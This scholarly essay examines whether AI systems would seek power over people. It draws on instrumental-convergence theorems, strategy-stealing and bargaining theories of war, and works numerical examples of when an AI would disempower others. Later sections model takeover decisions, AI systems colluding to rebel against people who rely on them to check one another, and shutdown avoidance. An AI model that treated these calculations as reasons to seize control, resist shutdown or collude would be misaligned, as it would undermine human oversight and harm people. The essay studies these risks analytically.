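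An agent with a broad goal might hold back because it also cares about others. Suppose the second agent would count ruining the first as a loss of 50 and values each extra unit of energy at 1. Ruining the first agent to gain 30 units wouldn't be worth it. But if the second agent could use those 30 units to build a machine that collected another 100, it would take them, because the gain would exceed 50. Thorstad uses the term "rapid swamping" for a degree of misalignment where achievable progress on some goal outweighs the harm of disempowering people. He thinks nobody has shown that AI systems will be misaligned to that degree. He suggests putting an upper bound on an agent's utility as one remedy. If no quantity of energy could be worth more than 40 to the second agent, no machine, however productive, would make it worth ruining the first.

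Bales considers it an open empirical question whether AI systems will have broad goals. His argument that they could incapacitate people just by acquiring resources depends heavily on the answer.

### Keeping a share by copying

Even if some AI systems have broad goals that conflict with people's, people would not necessarily lose influence to them. Suppose such systems control 1 percent of the world's resources and people control the other 99. Jessica Taylor argued that people could divide into 99 groups, each controlling 1 percent and using the same strategy as the AI systems. By symmetry, each group should expect to end up with as much influence as the AI systems, which leaves people with 99 percent.

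*The strategy-stealing assumption* (Paul Christiano, 2019) named the premise this argument depends on. The premise is that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of people of similar size has an analogous strategy that gains them a similar amount of flexible influence, meaning influence useful for many different goals.

The name "strategy-stealing" comes from a proof about games like noughts and crosses, where having an extra mark on the board never hurts. Suppose the second player had a strategy that always won. The first player could make any opening move, ignore it, and then use that strategy as though going second. Both players would be certain to win, which is impossible, so the second player has no such strategy. Trying to influence the future is only roughly like such a game, because the sides may not be symmetrical.

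Christiano offered the premise as an assumption for the sake of argument, and much of his post is about how it could fail. Most obviously, an AI may be able to think better than people, who can't copy that advantage unless they can build equally capable systems that work for them. It may also be easier to build AI systems for some goals than for others.

People also want more than influence over the distant future. They want to stay alive, to keep in touch with the world without losing their minds, and many other things that take resources. Suppose everybody's investments return 10 percent a year, and the AI reinvests everything while people spend enough on living that their holdings grow by only 4 percent. After about 82 years, the AI's 1 percent has become half of the total. People are then about 25 times richer, but their share has fallen from 99 percent to 50.

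In a later talk, Joe Carlsmith argues that this kind of competition might not favour good values even if people solve the technical problem of giving AI systems the goals they want. Systems that care about beauty or preventing suffering may lose to "locust-like" ones that pursue growth and power for their own sake.

Copying can also fail when the total isn't fixed. A group that wants others to have less may be willing to shrink the total, and copying it would only shrink the total further. Small groups also have less reason to contribute to things that benefit everyone, such as keeping down the risk of human extinction. Suppose a precaution uses 2 units and saves 100, spread in proportion to what each side owns. The side with 99 percent would gain 99 and willingly provide the 2 units, while the side with 1 percent would gain only 1 and refuse. If the large side provides them, the small side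 still gains its 1 unit without contributing.

Christiano also considered people who care less about the long term than an AI does. He thought they would suffer a one-time loss of influence, after which copying would work as before. Wei Dai, a commenter, replied that even a single loss could greatly reduce the universe's potential value. He also doubted that people could copy a strategy too subtle for them to understand. Christiano agreed that people might neglect the long-term future, and added to his list of failures that they might hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time.

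Wei Dai also pointed out that people in the discussion, himself included, had been conflating having a similar amount of influence with getting a good outcome. In the 82-year example, people who mainly want to live well have gained, while those who want a say in what most of the universe becomes have lost.

### How much there is and how much agents want

Agents that need more of a resource than is currently available may not have to fight over it if they can produce more. Suppose one town needs 60 megawatts of electricity, its neighbour needs 70, and the grid supplies 100. If the towns can build a plant that adds 50 megawatts, both will have enough, with 20 left over. An analyst who treated the supply as fixed would wrongly conclude that they have to fight over the missing 30. That conclusion could even cause a fight, if each town believed it and spent its money on seizing the grid instead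 of building the plant.

The opposite mistake is to treat a resource as unlimited because there is plenty now, even though demand for it has no ceiling. Suppose a data centre uses 20 of a grid's 100 megawatts. Its demand doubles every year, while the supply grows by 10 megawatts a year. It uses 40 of 110 megawatts after one year and 80 of 120 after two, and its neighbours may still see no cause for concern. After three years it needs 160, but the grid can supply only 130. If the data centre had never needed more than 80, the neighbours would have been right not to worry.

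## Whether disempowering others serves most goals

The data centre's neighbours could judge the danger only if they knew how much electricity it would eventually need. When nobody knows what an agent wants, we can only ask what agents in its position would do under most of the goals they might have. Tarsney built a framework that makes this question precise.

### Positions, lotteries and random goals

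Suppose an empty site will become a garden, a market or a car park, and an agent, A, has some say in which. We can draw A's situation as a decision tree that branches wherever A makes a choice or a chance event occurs, with every path ending in one of the three outcomes. A strategy specifies what A will do at each choice it might face, which can include tossing a coin to decide. A tree and a strategy together determine a **lottery**, which assigns a probability to each outcome.

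For example, A might be able to apply to plant a garden. The council grants half of all applications, and otherwise the site becomes a car park. A has a 50 percent chance of a garden if it applies and none if it doesn't. It can get a 25 percent chance by tossing a coin to decide whether to apply. It can't reach a lottery that includes any chance of the market. The wider the range of lotteries A can reach, the more power it has in Tarsney's sense.

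To represent ignorance about A's goals, he draws its utility function at random. Each outcome gets a utility between 0 and 1, and the draw has to meet three conditions:

1. It favours no outcome. If A might value the garden at 1, the market at 0.5 and the car park at 0, then it is just as likely to have the same three numbers in any other order.
2. It rules out no range of utilities.
3. It has no chance of giving every outcome the same utility, because an agent with such a utility function would have no goal.

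A "random agent" has a utility function drawn in this way, maximises expected utility and picks at random between options it values equally. Suppose we have a way of ranking positions, and a random agent must choose between two of them. The ranking is **weakly convergent** if the agent is always at least as likely to choose the higher position as the lower one, **strictly convergent** if it is always more likely to choose the higher position, and **absolutely convergent** if it always does so with probability 1. Each definition must hold for every draw that meets the three conditions.

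### Four ways to have more power

Tarsney compares positions in four ways and proves how strongly each comparison predicts a choice.

| Comparison | The first position gives more power than the second if | Convergence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inclusion | it offers every lottery the second offers, and at least one more | Strict |
| Interiority | its set of lotteries extends beyond the second's in every direction | Absolute |
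| Permuted inclusion | it passes the inclusion test once we swap the names of some outcomes | Weak |
| Permuted interiority | it passes the interiority test once we swap the names of some outcomes | Strict |

The proof for inclusion starts from the fact that extra lotteries never make an agent worse off. For any extra lottery, some utility function ranks it above everything in the smaller set, and so do all utility functions close enough to that one. A randomly drawn utility function has a positive probability of being one of these, in which case the agent strictly prefers the larger set. Otherwise the agent either strictly prefers the larger set because of another extra lottery or is indifferent and picks at random, so its probability of choosing the larger set is above one half.

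With interiority, every agent gains from the larger set, because it contains every lottery near the agent's favourite in the smaller set. One of these nearby lotteries moves a little probability from an outcome the agent likes less to one it likes more.

The permuted comparisons treat a choice between a garden and a market as giving as much power as a choice between a market and a car park. They cover many more pairs of positions but predict less. In Tarsney's example, one position offers a single lottery, with a 1/2 chance of a garden, 1/3 of a market and 1/6 of a car park. The other offers two lotteries, (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). Swapping the names "garden" and "market" turns the single lottery into the first of these two, so the second position gives more power by permuted inclusion. But agents that prefer gardens choose the first position and agents that prefer markets choose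 the second, and the two kinds are equally common, so neither position is chosen more often. The extra lottery only benefits agents that would have chosen the second position even without it.

These proofs are fairly simple, and their conclusions may follow just from how power is defined. Gallow makes this objection to a similar definition in *Instrumental Divergence*. If "power" means the ability to pursue your ends without giving anything up, then power is useful, but so is anything else that might serve some end and requires no sacrifice, such as free birthday candles.

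Tarsney replies that his results also apply to what agents will give up for a better position. If one position beats another by interiority, any random agent will accept some small risk of a bad outcome to get it. The results also support more specific claims, such as that survival is useful for most goals. Once an agent is destroyed, only one lottery remains, and the agent could usually have had that lottery by surviving and doing nothing. Similarly, an agent that receives free information can ignore it, so it loses no lotteries. Tarsney concedes that inclusion and interiority rarely hold exactly in practice, because almost every real choice rules out some option.

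### Why no ranking covers every choice

None of the four comparisons ranks every pair of positions. Tarsney proves that no numerical measure of power can both rank every pair and predict what a random agent is likely to choose.

His proof uses two positions. In the first, the agent can rule out one outcome, leaving the others equally likely. In the second, it can make one outcome three times as likely as each of the others. With our three outcomes, the agent can set the probabilities to 1/2, 1/2 and 0 in the first position, or 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5 in the second.

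An agent that is easy to please might value two outcomes at 1 and the third at 0. Its expected utility is 1 if it rules out the bad outcome and 0.8 if it boosts a good one. An agent that is hard to please might value one outcome at 1 and the others at 0. Its expected utility is 0.5 if it rules out one of the others and 0.6 if it boosts its favourite. A draw can meet all three conditions and still produce almost entirely agents of the first kind or almost entirely agents of the second. So whichever position a measure ranks higher, it predicts the wrong choice for some draws.

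Tarsney mentions one natural candidate for a measure of power, which averages the highest probability the agent can give to each set of outcomes. With three outcomes, being able to rule one out scores about 0.69 and being able to boost one scores 0.65. Hard-to-please agents still choose the ability to boost one, despite its lower score.

If we also assume that the three utilities are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, we can predict that two thirds of agents prefer to rule out an outcome, but that figure depends on this assumption.

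The example also shows that whether an action serves a goal depends on what "serving" means. If an agent values the outcomes at 1, 0.9 and 0, choosing the boost raises the probability of its favourite outcome from 0.5 to 0.6 but lowers its expected utility from 0.95 to 0.78. Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that convergence arguments like Bostrom's need an account of what it is to promote a goal.

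### When the other agent only gets in the way

Tarsney didn't apply his comparisons to disempowerment. The two cases that follow do, and their numbers are not his.

In the first case, A may choose any of the three uses for the site, but another agent, B, can object. B's objection succeeds with probability 0.4, in which case the site becomes a car park. B can't affect anything else. A can take away B's right to object without giving anything up and with no risk of failure.

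If B can object, A can reach a garden with probability 0.6, a market with probability 0.6, or a car park for certain. If B loses the right to object, A can reach all of these lotteries and many more, including a garden for certain. Removing B's right therefore gives A more power by inclusion and is strictly convergent.

An agent that values a garden at 1, a market at 0.5 and a car park at 0 raises its expected utility from 0.6 to 1 by disempowering others. An agent that likes the car park best gains nothing, because it could have had a car park anyway.

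Suppose the three utilities are independent and evenly spread between 0 and 1. A third of agents then prefer the car park, and the other two thirds gain from removing B's right. The highest of the three utilities averages 0.75 and the car park's averages 0.5. B's objection lowers A's utility by that average difference of 0.25 four times in ten, so the average gain across all agents is 0.1.

Any cost above 0.1 therefore outweighs the average benefit, but some agents gain much more than others. At a cost of exactly 0.1, about 42 percent of agents would still remove B's right, because they strongly prefer something to a car park. About 21 percent would do so at a cost of 0.2, and none would at a cost above 0.4. A cost of 0.07 is enough to make most agents leave B alone, even though it is smaller than the average benefit.

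If B's successful objection instead led to a random draw among the three uses, removing B's right would satisfy interiority, and every agent would gain something. Even an agent that prefers a car park would rather have a guaranteed one than a draw. The average gain would still be 0.1, so a goal can be absolutely convergent yet worth very little to the agents who share it.

### When the other agent also helps

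In the second case, B owns the only paving machine in town. If A works with B, B insists on paving the site, so it can become a market or a car park but not a garden. If A forces B out, A has only a spade, so the site can only become a garden.

Forcing B out lets A have the garden, but A can then no longer have the market or the car park. Only agents that like the garden best would do it, and they make up a third of the total. If utilities are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, the better of the market and the car park is worth 0.67 on average and the garden is worth 0.5, so an agent would lose about 0.17 on average by forcing B out. Agents that like the garden best would gain 0.25 on average.

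In the first case, B only subtracts from what A can do, while in the second B also adds to it. Disempowering B is a strictly convergent goal for A if, without B, A could do everything it can do with B in place and something more. If B adds even one lottery that A couldn't otherwise reach, this argument no longer applies.

Disempowering the other agent might still serve most goals. Suppose A can get only a market if B stays, but can choose between a garden and a car park if B is gone. Two thirds of agents would force B out, even though B makes the market possible. In other cases, we can't tell whether most agents would do so. Suppose A can rule out any one outcome with B's help but can only boost one without it, with the same probabilities as in Tarsney's proof. Easy-to-please agents would keep B as a protector, while hard-to-please agents would get rid of B.

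Applying the condition means counting everything the other agent might do later. A neighbour who objects to A's plans this year might lend A a digger next year. If A expects that, the neighbour is more like the owner of the paving machine than like B in the first case. Markets, specialised work and shared information all let agents add to what others can do, so an agent who only gets in the way is a rather special case.

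### Near-absolute power and a crowded world

Tarsney thinks convergence is more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute power. No position is better for any agent than absolute power, because it lets the agent choose its favourite outcome. Nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive, since a small change in the available lotteries affects expected utility only slightly.

Suppose there are 99 possible outcomes, whose utilities are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1. An agent with absolute power gets its favourite, which is worth 0.99 on average. An agent with no influence can expect about 0.5, so it would accept up to a 49 percent risk of an outcome worth 0 for a chance at absolute power. But if it could already expect 0.95, it would accept a risk of only 4 percent. Near-absolute power will tempt most agents unless their prospects are already very good, an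 exception Tarsney himself makes, or pursuing it has very serious drawbacks.

An agent that wants absolute power has a reason to disempower people who, unlike the friends ordering pizza, won't defer, because they can stand in its way.

Tarsney expects that we can learn relatively little from convergence in a world with many strong parties. In such a world, even the most powerful individuals can't hope for anything like absolute power, and pursuing power usually means taking great risks and giving up things such as a quiet private life.

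In the first case, the gain from removing one agent's right to object depends on how many other agents have that right. Suppose ten agents can object to A's choice, and each succeeds independently with probability 0.4. If any objection succeeds, the site becomes a car park, so A gets its way 0.6 percent of the time. Removing one agent's right raises this to 1 percent, an average gain of about 0.001. Removing the last remaining right gives an average gain of 0.1, about a hundred times as much, and removing all ten at once gives about 0.25.

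Removing any one of these rights is strictly convergent because it always enlarges A's set of lotteries. But when there are ten rights, almost any downside will stop A from removing just one. A would have a much stronger reason to start if it could remove all ten together, or expected to remove them all one by one.

### From useful to pursued

Like Thorstad in his bank robbery example, Gallow separates what would help an agent from what it would be rational for the agent to pursue. Gallow says being a billionaire might help him achieve his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become one because he values the time it would take more than the money and would probably fail.

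Some people have told him that a superintelligent agent would be more likely to pursue power because acquiring it would have only small drawbacks for the agent. He answers that a drawback is something the agent doesn't want, so we can't assume the drawbacks are small if we know nothing about what it wants. This is a fair point about the agent's dislikes, but great ability could still raise the chance of success or save resources for many different goals.

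Gallow also questions whether different acts can lead to the same outcome. In the first case, we treated a garden that B had the chance to oppose and a garden planted after A silenced B as the same outcome, but A might care how it got its garden. Gallow thinks that for real decisions, we should describe outcomes in enough detail to include the act that led to them. If we do, no lottery is available both with and without B's right to object, so Inclusion fails.

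Permuted inclusion still holds, because we can swap the names of each outcome and its counterpart. Tarsney's theorem now guarantees only that a random agent is at least as likely to remove B's right as not. If agents' utilities for the six outcomes (each use of the site, with and without B's right) are independent and evenly spread, about 65 percent of agents would remove the right. The figure was 83 percent when A didn't care how it got its garden, including indifferent agents that decided by coin toss.

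This remaining tendency resembles one that Gallow finds. If we sample an agent's desires at random, the agent is equally likely to prefer either of two fixed plans. But when there are several plans, those that leave less to chance are somewhat more likely to be the best. In the first case, removing B's right makes the outcome more certain.

He doubts that this extends to an AI system eliminating humanity. The result might depend on how people responded, which could be harder to predict than the result of leaving them alone. He also finds a tendency towards choices that allow more choices later, but having other agents around tends to force more decisions on an agent, so a future without them might involve fewer choices. This tendency also differs from self-preservation. Suppose an agent can either take a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette, and it faces the same choice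 each time it survives. All else equal, if its desires are random and it can commit to a plan in advance, it is much more likely to play, because most of the available plans begin with playing.

Gallow adds that something can be more likely than the alternatives and still be unlikely. A person asked to pick a number up to a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but is unlikely to say either. Yet the danger isn't negligible just because we don't know what an agent desires. Gallow proves that if we describe outcomes in this detailed way, an agent with random desires and four options will choose any given option with a probability of at least 12.5 percent. Tarsney remarks that even a 50 percent chance that the first superintelligent agent will seek power would be more than enough to worry about.

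In 2024 Thorstad also used his point about designers to criticise later theorems on power-seeking, arguing that they show only what might happen if nobody used judgment in choosing an agent's goals. He also objected that the agent in such models is clever enough to disempower humanity but too simple to recognise the reasons against it.

His later paper focuses on the step of swapping utilities between outcomes. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. He would rob her if these values were swapped, but that is no evidence of what he will do, and he denies that he could easily have had the swapped values. Most rearrangements of his values would also favour some crime, because there are many ways to harm her and only one way to help, but that doesn't make him likely to commit one.

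Counting outcomes can mislead in another way. A theorem by Turner and colleagues implies that avoiding shutdown is the better choice for most goals, because a model often represents shutdown as one state with no way out, while staying on leads to many states. Thorstad replaces that one state with Dreamland, a large network of states in which the agent only does harmless things such as counting sheep. By the same theorem, entering Dreamland would then be the better choice for most goals. One could reply that a sensible agent would regard all the sheep-counting states as much the same. But then counting states isn't enough, and we have to ask what the agent cares about.

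The paving machine example has the same problem. If we count ten kinds of garden as separate outcomes with independent utilities, A can choose among ten outcomes without B and only two with B, so forcing B out suits five sixths of random agents instead of one third. The right count depends on whether A cares about the differences between the gardens.

Tarsney can accept much of this. He says he has not argued that real AI systems will have anything like random goals, and he acknowledges that their values might predictably make them disinclined to seek power. His results concern what to expect when we know almost nothing about an agent's goals, so if we know something about how its designers trained it, we should use that knowledge.

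Tarsney also considers an agent that intrinsically dislikes seeking power. If such agents are possible, no goal is absolutely convergent, since a strong enough dislike can outweigh any benefit. But he thinks that if we know nothing about the agent, it is just as likely to like power intrinsically as to dislike it, so weak and strict convergence may still hold.

An agent that seeks power may also care about others, as the chess robot might care about the student. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne compare AI systems to states, which seek power but don't necessarily destroy every competitor, partly because they may care somewhat about the welfare of people elsewhere.

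Thorstad suggests that designers could build in restraint by multiplying the utility of an act by the probability that people would judge it morally non-catastrophic. Suppose A wants a garden, and silencing B has a utility of 1 for that goal while leaving B alone has a utility of 0.6. If A estimates a 50 percent probability that people would judge silencing B non-catastrophic, and 100 percent for leaving B alone, the adjusted utilities are 0.5 and 0.6, so A would leave B alone. This relies on A estimating the probability honestly and on designers being able to make A follow the rule.

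Thorstad offers an exchange with GPT-4o, a language model, as evidence that current systems understand such reasons. Asked to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, the model replied that it would not infect everybody with tumours to speed up its research. This shows that the model can recognise a moral objection, but it is weak evidence of what a system would do if it had the opportunity to act.

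### "Other things equal"

In the first case, two thirds of goals would go better, other things equal, if B couldn't object, but this doesn't mean that A will probably stop B from objecting. In that case, A loses nothing by removing B's right, the removal is certain to work, and A doesn't care about B. If A instead loses 0.07 by removing the right, and nothing else changes, most agents leave B alone.

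Almost any business could do more of what it wants if the tax office couldn't fine it, but hardly any business tries to disable the tax office. The attempt would probably fail and might ruin the business. Taxes also pay for the courts that enforce its contracts. The prediction that an agent will try to disempower others would be more plausible for a business that could disable the tax office easily and safely, and could enforce its own contracts.

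## When taking control pays better than trade

A business that found a way to disable the tax office would still have to compare the attempt with simply paying its taxes. An agent that wants what others hold does better by taking control than by dealing with them peacefully if

chance of success × value of control − cost of the attempt > value of the best peaceful option

The value of control is what the agent would have after winning, which can be much less than what it set out to take. Carlsmith (2024), in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, imagines someone who would gladly rule a flourishing kingdom but could conquer it only by destroying it with nuclear weapons. The agent also risks whatever would happen to it if the attempt failed. Its best peaceful option depends on the other side, which may offer a good deal to avoid a fight.

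### Why a deal usually beats a fight

Wars destroy lives and wealth, yet states keep fighting them. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist Fearon (1995) argued that most explanations of war don't show why the two sides couldn't have agreed on roughly the same outcome without fighting.

Suppose A and B both want a prize worth 1, which they can divide. If they fight, A has a 70 percent chance of winning all of it, and each side loses 0.2 by fighting. Fighting is then worth 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5 to A and 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1 to B. A prefers any share above 0.5 to a fight, and B prefers any share above 0.1, which leaves up to 0.9 for A. Any split that gives A between 0.5 and 0.9 is therefore better for both than fighting.

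In general, if A wins with probability p and the costs are c_A and c_B, the **bargaining range** runs from p − c_A to p + c_B. Its width is the combined cost of fighting, so a stronger A shifts the range but doesn't remove it. If A's chance of winning rose to 95 percent, fighting would be worth −0.15 to B, so B would rather hand over the whole prize than fight.

A positive expected gain from fighting doesn't explain a war. Fighting is worth 0.5 to A, which is better than nothing but worse than the 0.7 it might get by negotiating.

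The result holds only if neither side would rather have an even chance of everything than a certain half, and if each side acts as a single agent that bears the losses from its own wars. In *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006), rulers whose chances of staying in office improve after a victory may choose to fight even when a settlement would leave their country with more.

Fearon also assumed that the two sides can divide the prize, though he thought they nearly always could, for instance by adding money to the deal. Powell points out that even a throne, which only one person can occupy, leaves room for a bargain. The two sides could draw lots, with a 70 percent chance for A and 30 percent for B, and avoid the losses of war. But if B won, A would have nothing and could still get 0.5 by fighting. The draw would prevent war only if something stopped the loser from fighting.

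### When the sides misjudge each other

The two sides may also disagree about who would win. If A thinks it has a 70 percent chance and B thinks it has an 80 percent chance, A wants at least 0.5 and B at least 0.6, so no split gives them both enough.

They could try to settle the disagreement by sharing what they know, but each would get a better deal by seeming stronger than it is. Revealing a real strength can also destroy it. Before the war of 1904, Russia's leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty if Japan attacked immediately. Japan had much better intelligence about both armies. Fearon explains that the Russians would have had no reason to believe boasts about Japan's army, and that revealing how Japan planned to win would have made the plan less likely to work.

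Powell accepts that such uncertainty matters but doubts that it explains every war. After a few years of civil war, each side usually knows the other's strength quite well, yet many of these wars continue. In 1939 Britain became more willing to fight as it grew more certain of what Hitler wanted. A few days before the war, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote that he could see no way of accommodating Hitler if Hitler really meant to annex land in the East.

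### When a good deal today can't last

Suppose A and B understand each other perfectly, but A is about to become weaker. The prize is now worth 1 in each of five periods. A's chance of winning a war is 70 percent in the first period and 30 percent from then on. They can fight only once, and the winner keeps the prize for all the remaining periods. Each side again loses 0.2 by fighting.

If A fights at once, it can expect 0.7 × 5 − 0.2 = 3.3, and B can expect 0.3 × 5 − 0.2 = 1.3. Their combined 4.6 is less than the prizes' total of 5, so they could both do better with a deal. For example, B could let A have 0.7 in every period, which would give A 3.5 and B 1.5.

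But B has no reason to keep this promise after the first period. By then B could fight for the four remaining prizes and expect 0.7 × 4 − 0.2 = 2.6, whereas keeping the promise would give it only 1.2. A knows that B will insist on at least 2.6, leaving A at most 1.4. Even if B gives A all of the first prize, waiting is worth at most 1 + 1.4 = 2.4 to A. A therefore attacks, and both end up worse off than if B could have committed to the deal.

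Fearon calls this a **commitment problem**. A is afraid of the peace terms it will have to accept, not of a later attack by B. A doesn't have to think that B is greedy or dishonest, because any agent in B's position could demand more.

Powell found a general condition for this kind of breakdown. The sides fight when the amount the rising side could get by force grows from one period to the next by more than peace would save in total. In the example, war is worth 1.3 to B in the first period and 2.6 in the second, an increase of 1.3, while peace would save only 0.4.

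A slower decline is less dangerous. If A's chance fell by ten percentage points each period, from 70 to 30 percent over the five periods, waiting could be worth as much as 3.6 to A, but only if B bargained generously. If B drove the hardest bargain it could in every period, waiting would be worth only 3.2, and A would still attack.

B might even gain by giving up some of its new strength. If it could keep A's chance from falling below 55 percent, waiting could be worth up to 3.4 to A, enough to prevent the war. B would then get at least 1.6 instead of the 1.3 it expects from fighting. Fearon sees something like this in the old European practice of compensation, in which a state that gained territory let its rivals gain some too.

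In 1914, fear of Russia's growing army made German leaders more willing to risk war. Russia might have liked to promise not to use its future strength to press Austria in the Balkans, but nobody could have enforced the promise. Fearon doesn't think this fear caused the war by itself.

A concession can also shift the balance of power. In 1939 Finland refused to cede some tiny islands that Stalin seems to have wanted for the defence of Leningrad, partly because the Finns expected him to use them to demand more concessions. The refusal led to a war that, in Fearon's view, both sides clearly wanted to avoid.

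Even when neither side is rising, attacking can be worth more than peace if deterrence requires continual military spending. Suppose A and B are evenly matched and split the prize equally, but each must spend 0.1 per period on an army to deter the other. Five periods of peace are worth 2.5 − 0.5 = 2 to each. An immediate attack is worth 2.5 − 0.2 − 0.1 = 2.2, after subtracting the losses from fighting and one period of army spending, because nobody is left to deter afterwards. Powell quotes a 1953 letter in which President Eisenhower worried that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war or dictatorship. Both sides would do better still if they disarmed, but they would again have to trust each other to keep the agreement.

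These models explain how war can be rational but are less useful for predicting a particular war. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, so that explaining why one dispute ended in war is like explaining why a coin came up heads.

### Fear, weapons and who gains more

Hobbes had already argued in *Leviathan* that fear could make peaceful people aggressive. He wrote that some people would be content with what they have, but because others enjoy conquest, the contented can't survive for long by defence alone and have to increase their own power by attacking first. His remedy was a ruler strong enough to make everyone keep their agreements.

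Fearon gives the example of two gunslingers in a town without a sheriff. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both would rather live in peace than fight a duel. Meeting every day doesn't help them keep the peace, because the one who is killed can't punish the other for breaking it.

An advantage to attacking first can narrow or eliminate the range of splits that keep the peace. In the single-prize example, suppose A wins 80 percent of the time if it attacks first but only 60 percent if B does. A can then expect 0.6 from a surprise attack, and B can expect 0.2 from one. Neither will attack if A's share is between 0.6 and 0.8, a range half as wide as the original. If A's chances were 95 and 45 percent instead, A would need 0.75 and B would need 0.35, which add up to more than the whole prize, so no split would prevent an attack. Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages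 are often this large, since Europe's leaders had the same weapons before July 1914 and had stayed at peace.

Arming for protection can have a similar effect. International relations scholars call it a **security dilemma** when one state's efforts to make itself safer make another less safe. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that its severity depends on whether attack or defence has the advantage, and whether states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. A fortress protects its owner without threatening a distant neighbour, but a tank can be used for attack or defence. The dilemma is worst when attack has the advantage and the weapons look alike, because even a state that wants only safety has to buy weapons that alarm its neighbours.

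In the bargaining model, Jervis's offense-defense balance affects how much a side gains by striking first. His other variable, whether offensive weapons can be distinguished from defensive ones, affects what each side can learn about the other's intentions. Fearon thinks the security dilemma may well explain arms races but doesn't by itself explain why two frightened states can't make a deal. He also warns that "offensive advantage" has several meanings. Weapons that make total defeat more likely for either side might make cautious states less willing to fight.

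Trade can cause the same worry as weapons if one side gains more from it. Joseph Grieco argued in 1988 that states often refuse beneficial deals because a partner would benefit more. He wrote a state's utility as V − k(W − V), where V is its own payoff, W is its partner's, and k measures how much the state minds being behind.

For example, the bridge between East and West would give West four more projects a year but increase East's lead by six, so West's utility would change by 4 − 6k. West refuses the bridge if k is more than two thirds.

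Duncan Snidal replied in 1991 that such concerns matter much less when there are more than two states. Suppose a third village, South, stays at eight projects a year, and West compares itself with the average of the other two. The bridge puts West six projects further behind East but four further ahead of South, so West falls one project relative to the average and its utility changes by 4 − k. West would have to care six times as much about its position to refuse the bridge as it would if East were the only other village.

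Powell, also in 1991, questioned whether states care about relative gains for their own sake. In his account, they worry about a partner's larger gain when the partner could later use it to attack them. If East would lose more in a war than it could win, its lead in school building is no threat to West. If conquest would involve few losses, the bridge could lead to the same commitment problem as a sudden shift in military power. Gilpin's concern about who would win a later war is therefore a reason to refuse the bridge only when the losses from fighting would be low enough to make war a serious option.

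### Could AI systems do better by force?

*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* uses Fearon's argument to claim that pre-emptive war is a significant risk as one state gets close to building a superintelligence. A state that expects a rival to gain overwhelming power very soon is in A's position in the five-period example, though its decline may be even steeper.

The comparison also applies to AI systems that might seek power themselves. Bales argues that such a system would have reason to seek power over people only if it were neither too weak nor too strong. A weak system would probably fail, and a very strong one would gain little from controlling people because it could do any work better than they could and would have little to fear from them.

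If AI improves gradually, some system will probably pass through this range. But Bales thinks the range might not exist, because any system able to control people may already be too capable to need their labour or fear their anger. People still wouldn't be safe. A system with no use for them would have one less reason to avoid harming them, and it might still want their resources if its goals were broad.

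Even within the range, Bales doubts that force would always be the best method. People would retaliate, probably with the help of the AI systems they still controlled. If several strong systems were competing, people could ally with some against others. Trade would let a system benefit from human labour without running these risks.

Having many AI systems could also make trade a weaker safeguard. Bales cites research finding that two countries are less likely to go to war if they trade with each other, but that having many trading partners can make war more likely, because each country then depends less on any one partner. A lone AI system might therefore have more reason to protect its trade with people, even though it would have fewer rivals to fear.

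Trade can also be a way to gain power over others. Critics have accused both the US-backed Bretton Woods institutions and China's Belt and Road Initiative of this. An AI system might also gain power through economic pressure and manipulation. Bales thinks the claim that these methods would disempower people needs more argument than the claim that force would.

### Easy takeovers and difficult ones

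Carlsmith breaks an AI system's decision into parts that people could try to change. In a later essay, Carlsmith gives the example of an employee who could hack her company's payment system. She has an even chance of getting away with $10 million, but she would then have to live on the run. Her choice depends on how much she likes her present life, how much she wants the money if she has to live on the run, how much she minds lying and stealing, and how bad it would be to get caught.

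Suppose she values her present life at 50, getting the money and living on the run at 90, and getting caught at 0. She also counts the lying and stealing as a loss of 20 if she succeeds. With a 50 percent chance of success, the theft is worth 0.5 × (90 − 20) = 35, so she stays honest. If her job became so miserable that her present life was worth only 30, she would steal. A better security system could stop her by cutting her chance of success to 40 percent, which would make the theft worth 28.

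Carlsmith distinguishes changing an agent's motives from changing its options. He thinks people working on AI safety have focused too much on perfecting either one. Societies prevent crime by combining the two, teaching children that theft is wrong and locking doors.

As Carlsmith reconstructs it, the classic argument that a superintelligent AI would take over the world assumes that the AI could do so easily and in many different ways. The AI would then hardly have to consider failure, much like an agent with the near-absolute power Tarsney describes. If it refused to lie, it could find a route that didn't require lying. Even a slight benefit from ruling the world might make the attempt worthwhile.

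Carlsmith discusses a case from Bostrom in which a system that wants only to make at least one paperclip takes over the world to check repeatedly that the paperclip exists. If the system is already 99.9 percent sure that it does, more checking can raise its expected utility by at most 0.001. If an attempted takeover had even a 1 percent chance of getting the paperclip destroyed, the attempt would lower its expected utility by about 0.01, so the system would do better not to try.

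It also matters how many routes to power a system has. If it could take over only by hacking data centres and deceiving people, training it to avoid those acts might be enough. Carlsmith thinks fairly imprecise training could work in some such cases.

Carlsmith finds it disturbingly plausible that the first superintelligent system could take over easily if AI improved very fast. But slightly weaker systems would already exist when it arrived, some of them guarding against it, and competing projects might be close behind.

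Relying on AI systems to restrain one another is risky, because they could join forces. Suppose each of four systems values complete control at 1, a quarter share of control at 0.25 and peaceful work at 0.15. A system acting alone has a 10 percent chance of success, so an attempt is worth 0.1, and the system does better by continuing to work. If all four act together, their chance is 80 percent, and each can expect 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2, which is more than it gets from working, so they would rebel. Carlsmith adds that people would also be in trouble if each system stopped working for them and went its own way, without coordinating with the others.

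### Would rights for AI make trade the better choice?

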